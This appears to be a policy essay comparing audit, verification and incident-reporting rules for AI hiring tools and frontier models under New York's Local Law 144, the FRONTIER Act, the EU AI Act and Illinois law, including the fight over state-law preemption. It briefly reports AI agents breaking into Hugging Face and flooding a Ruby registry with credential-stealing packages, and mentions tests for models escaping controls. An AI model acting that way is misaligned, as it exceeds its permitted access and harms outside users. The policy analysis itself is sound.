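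For more than five months, Dutta and colleagues had their program score real patients in working hospitals without showing staff the scores, so the scores couldn't change anyone's treatment. A developer could test a new model the same way, by having it propose actions on real tasks without carrying them out. This would work best for single decisions. In a long task, each step depends on the result of the last one, so the trial would soon differ from what would really have happened.

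Monitoring after release shows actual use, but the system may affect what is being measured. A sepsis alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert can count as correct because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals switched to the new version. For catastrophic risk, monitoring also has to cover the developer's own use before release.

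Incident data are more useful for finding new problems than for measuring how often they occur. Ten reports about a hiring tool could come from 100 applicants or from a million. Researchers who study present harms can often find out how many people a tool was used on and calculate a rate. For catastrophes there should be no cases to count, so reports of near misses and new tests based on them matter more.

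Tests of the whole system serve both communities well. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators makes this point about frontier models, whose abilities depend on the tools, memory and budget an evaluator gives them. Fathom campaigns for independent verification and has an interest in such tests, but the sepsis studies support the same conclusion, since an accurate score doesn't help a patient if nurses have learned to ignore the alarm. Wider tests also add the variation that Reuel describes, so auditors need more runs and can be less certain about what caused a failure.

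Expiry dates, which Brundage and colleagues want for frontier audits, also serve both communities and are easy to write into a rule. More than 100 health care organisations still used Epic's original sepsis alarm in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released a better version. An enforced expiry date would have required each organisation to test the alarm on its own patients, replace it or switch it off.

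## Whether one law can cover both kinds of harm

People who agree that the law should require "transparency" and "independent audits" can still have different laws in mind. Suppose an employer in New York screens job applicants with a program that a small software company built on a frontier developer's model. A civil rights group wants an audit of whether the program rejects too many women, while a group worried about loss of control wants an audit of whether the model could escape the developer's test environment. The two auditors would visit different companies, and neither group could answer its question from the other's audit.

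Optimists say one law can require audits for both kinds of harm. Sceptics suspect that one audit will get most of the money and attention, or that legislators will give up one to get the other. By late 2026, Europe had a law intended to require both, and Congress had received a bill proposing such a trade.

### A hiring tool and a frontier model

New York City's Local Law 144 already applies to the employer in this example. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would apply to the developer.

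| | Hiring tool, Local Law 144 | Frontier model, FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The employer or employment agency that uses the tool | The company that trained the model |
| What triggers the duty | Using the tool to screen people for a job or promotion | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training; the audits also depend on revenue and spending |
| Harm in question | Lower selection rates by sex, race or ethnicity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
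| Who gets the findings | Anyone who visits the employer's website | Federal officials and state attorneys general who ask for them; the public gets a redacted copy |
| How often | Within the year before use | Yearly for large developers; also at least every six months for very large ones |
| Remedy for a bad result | None under this law, though discrimination law still applies | The largest developers must say what they will do; officials can suspend a model if a catastrophe is imminent |

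Most of these differences follow from the kind of harm being regulated. A hiring tool can discriminate even if it is a simple formula running on a laptop, so a rule based on a computing power threshold would not cover it. A rule triggered by use would apply too late for a frontier model.

The federal bill's size thresholds leave a gap. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company with no revenue that spent $3 billion on a dangerous model would escape the audits, unless its affiliates had enough revenue. It would still have to report incidents, and the government could still suspend its model. A revenue test suits catastrophic risk badly, though it makes some sense for present harms, because a company without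 customers is unlikely to have harmed many people yet.

The two laws also treat results differently. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish a ratio but sets no passing mark. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a verifier who compared only expected values would pass the model. The developer and its customers would get much of the benefit, while other people could suffer most of the damage.

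Weighing a tool's benefits against its harms would be an unacceptable test for discrimination. An employer whose tool rejects more women than men can't defend it by arguing that the software saves more money than the rejected women lost. A law that applied a single idea of "acceptable risk" to both kinds of harm would weaken existing civil rights law.

### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union put rules for both kinds of harm into one statute, in two stages. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act originally covered only AI systems with a specific intended purpose. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

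The Act's older rules depend on what the AI is used for. The Act classes AI for hiring, credit, education, policing and some other purposes as high-risk. The provider must manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet the accuracy duty in Article 15. People can ask the organisation that used the system to explain a decision that seriously affected them. National authorities do most of the enforcement. But providers of hiring software may assess their own compliance, so the Act doesn't require the outside audit that New York's law does.

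The newer rules depend on a model's capabilities. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test and secure the model, reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code. The code names four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also expects developers to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified one. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions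 fundamental rights, but the code's four named risks don't include them, so an applicant's best protection is in the older rules.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The high-risk duties for hiring software were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and those for AI in products to August 2028.

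Enforcement on frontier models began at least 16 months before enforcement on hiring tools. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so this gap doesn't prove that European legislators care more about catastrophes. The Act's outright bans, including one on most software that infers employees' emotions at work, have also applied since February 2025. But someone who accepted the newer rules on frontier models in exchange for the older ones on high-risk systems would have got only the frontier model rules on time.

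The two halves of the law overlap in places. A model developer has to tell companies that build on its model what the model can do and where it falls short, and the maker of a hiring tool could use this information in its own tests. The AI Office can also supervise a product if the same company built both the product and the underlying model, as when a frontier developer sells its own recruitment assistant.

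The most ambitious shared part is the definition of a serious incident, but it fits models badly. Legislators wrote it for AI systems and reused it for models unchanged. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the only clause that plausibly applied was the one on serious harm to property. The Institute for Law & AI explains that "property" in that clause seems to mean physical objects, and the agents hadn't damaged any.

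The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but didn't report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI suspects legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

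### American laws for catastrophic risk alone

Illinois wrote separate laws for the two kinds of harm. From 2028, SB 315 requires yearly audits of the largest frontier developers, but these check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Hiring comes under a different law, in force since January 2026, which makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. A rejected applicant can rely on that law whatever happens to SB 315. The drawback of separate laws is that the frontier auditors have no duty to pass on anything they learn about bias.

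The FRONTIER Act would go further than Illinois on catastrophic risk. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large ones would also have to hire an independent verification organisation with a federal licence to judge whether their precautions are good enough, including precautions for models they use only internally. The process would go like this:

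1. The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations.
3. The verifier has seven days to say whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer sends the key findings and the verifier's opinion to the department.

If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods. Disobeying could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

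This answers much of the complaint that audits only record dangers, but it doesn't cover the time between a bad report and an imminent catastrophe. The bill doesn't require a developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations, though later regulations might. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for government powers to make companies close gaps earlier.

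### The trade in the June package

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft combined twice-yearly audits of the largest developers with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. Lawyers call such a ban preemption because federal law takes the place of state law.

States could still have regulated how people use AI. But Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the bar would cover California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would also have covered parts of a California law on watermarking AI content. The package therefore offered an audit to people worried about catastrophe, but would have blocked a disclosure requirement useful to researchers of present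 harms, who want information about training data.

Some industry groups accepted the trade. Tech Times reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Google and Microsoft, backed the draft because it wanted a national standard. The Center for Data Innovation, a research group, called the draft's core a step in the right direction and praised its audit and disclosure rules.

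Labour and consumer groups rejected the draft. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, called its position a "hard no". Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the draft did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, fraud or deepfakes, and left oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. A House Democratic commission on AI also rejected the draft as a basis for talks.

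Groups that wanted stronger action on advanced AI also refused. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from dealing with new harms.

The alliance passed this test, since the safety groups quoted didn't accept the audits and leave the other groups to bear the losses. But the test was easier than it looks, because the draft would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so people worried about catastrophe stood to lose something too. A bill that kept those laws and barred only state rules on training data or bias would be a harder test. The groups also needed less agreement to oppose a bill together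 than they would need to write one.

Some of the opposition overstated what the draft would do. The AFL-CIO's letter said it would remove state protection against algorithmic firing, wage manipulation and surveillance, but those protections are mostly rules about use, which the draft left alone. The unions still had reason to worry about where courts would draw the line between use and development. A state that makes an employer test its hiring software for bias is regulating use, but if it makes the seller run the same test before release, it is arguably regulating development.

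The sponsors then split the draft into several bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, with substantial changes.

| Subject | June draft | Bill as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | At least twice a year, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | At least twice a year, for very large developers only |
| Yearly compliance audit | Not a separate main feature | Required of all large developers |
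| State laws | Three-year bar on laws about model development | Bar with no end date, limited to disclosure, audits and incident reports on frontier AI |
| California's training-data law | Barred | Probably survives, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk |
| State frontier safety laws | Replaced | Still the target |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Not in this bill |

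The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the July clause targets. It says the clause does not affect general laws, rules on use or laws that protect minors. The July clause therefore restored most of what researchers of present harms would have lost under the June draft, but it made the temporary bar on state catastrophic-risk laws permanent.

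One part of the July clause might still affect present harms. It bars states from imposing new duties on developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the first half of that clause doesn't mention catastrophe. A state rule requiring chatbot companies to report cases in which a model encouraged an adult to self-harm might therefore be disputed. The same rule for children would be safe, because the bill protects laws about minors.

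Industry's case for a single standard is weaker for these requirements than for AI law in general. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. That may be true of fifty different laws on chatbots or hiring, but hardly any small business trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. The article also reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July bill comes close to that division, although he criticised a three-year bar that was in the June draft.

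Trahan has since moved further toward the critics. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill that would make federal law a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. The full text had not appeared by 29 November. Under such a bill, someone would have to decide which law is more protective. If a state law covered more kinds of incident than the federal law but gave companies ten days to report instead of three, it would be stronger in one respect and weaker in the other.

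The bill's prospects are poor in this Congress and uncertain in the next. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the original version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January lapses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, rejects any federal law that acts as a ceiling and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

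A floor would also test whether companies still support audits, because it would take away much of the uniformity that industry groups wanted in return. OpenAI told CBS News that it supported the bill's audits but not the whole bill, so its position doesn't settle the question. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits, but he didn't mention civil rights groups. The coalition most likely to pass an audit law may not be an alliance between researchers of present harms and researchers of catastrophic risk.

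### Designs that might serve both

A shared office for incident reports is the easiest part to build, because both kinds of report need a form, a deadline, confidentiality rules and staff who can investigate. They don't need the same definition of an incident, and the Hugging Face attack is a good reason to avoid a single definition, since it fits both the EU's wording and SB 53's poorly. The attack might also fall outside Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

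The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California list events a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, and require developers to report them whether or not harm follows. The same approach could work for hiring, where a company can observe an adverse impact ratio below 0.8 in its own records and could report it before any applicant has proved discrimination. One office could keep both lists and update them separately.

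The office would also have to keep separate queues for the two kinds of harm. It might get 10,000 complaints about hiring software in a year and a dozen reports of models evading their controls. In a single queue, those reports could wait behind the complaints, or officials could give the reports all their attention and never reach the complaints. The FRONTIER Act has a version of this problem. It would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but it would require officials to review only developers' reports, not the public's. That may be a sensible use of staff for catastrophic risk, but the people affected by present harms are often the best source of information about them.

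The same rules for auditors could also work for both kinds of harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly auditor and the developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The audit report would have to describe its methods and any conflicts of interest. Those rules could apply to audits of AI used in hiring with hardly any changes. Similarly, California has begun registering auditors under rules that are the same whatever harm the auditors examine.

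The test standards should stay separate. An auditor would need a general registration and a further qualification for each kind of harm it assesses, such as discrimination or sabotage, much as a pilot needs a licence and a further qualification to fly a particular type of airliner. Otherwise a firm that has only calculated selection rates could offer to assess a frontier model, and a firm of security specialists could offer to certify hiring software.

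Some rules for frontier verifiers shouldn't apply to auditors who check for present harms. The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Without some protection, perhaps no firm would take the work, because a single mistake could bankrupt it. Ordinary insurance could cover the damage from a careless hiring audit, so a hiring auditor doesn't need the same immunity, and granting it would remove a reason to be careful.

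In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose pairing two kinds of evaluator. They were responding to a plan from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body modelled on the one American brokers fund to oversee themselves. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of release in the United States.

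Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public wouldn't trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and left out jobs, privacy and inequality. They suggest that an organisation with expertise in national security, such as the research institute RAND, work alongside one with expertise in civil rights, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Under their proposal, AI companies could fund shared testing equipment but not the writing of standards, and funding for assessments of people's rights would be protected separately.

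Giving each evaluator its own budget and time may be the most important condition. If both evaluators shared one budget and one 30-day window, investigating a worrying result on biological weapons would probably use up both. A civil rights evaluator with its own money and time could send the model thousands of matched CVs that differed only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity, and warn every company that planned to build on the model about any bias it found.

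A paired evaluation of the model couldn't show whom a particular employer would hire, because the software company might add its own scoring rules, and the employer would choose the cut-off and decide how much weight to give the interview. The evaluation could find a fault in the model before it spread to many products, but the applicant in New York would still need an audit of the program that rejected her.
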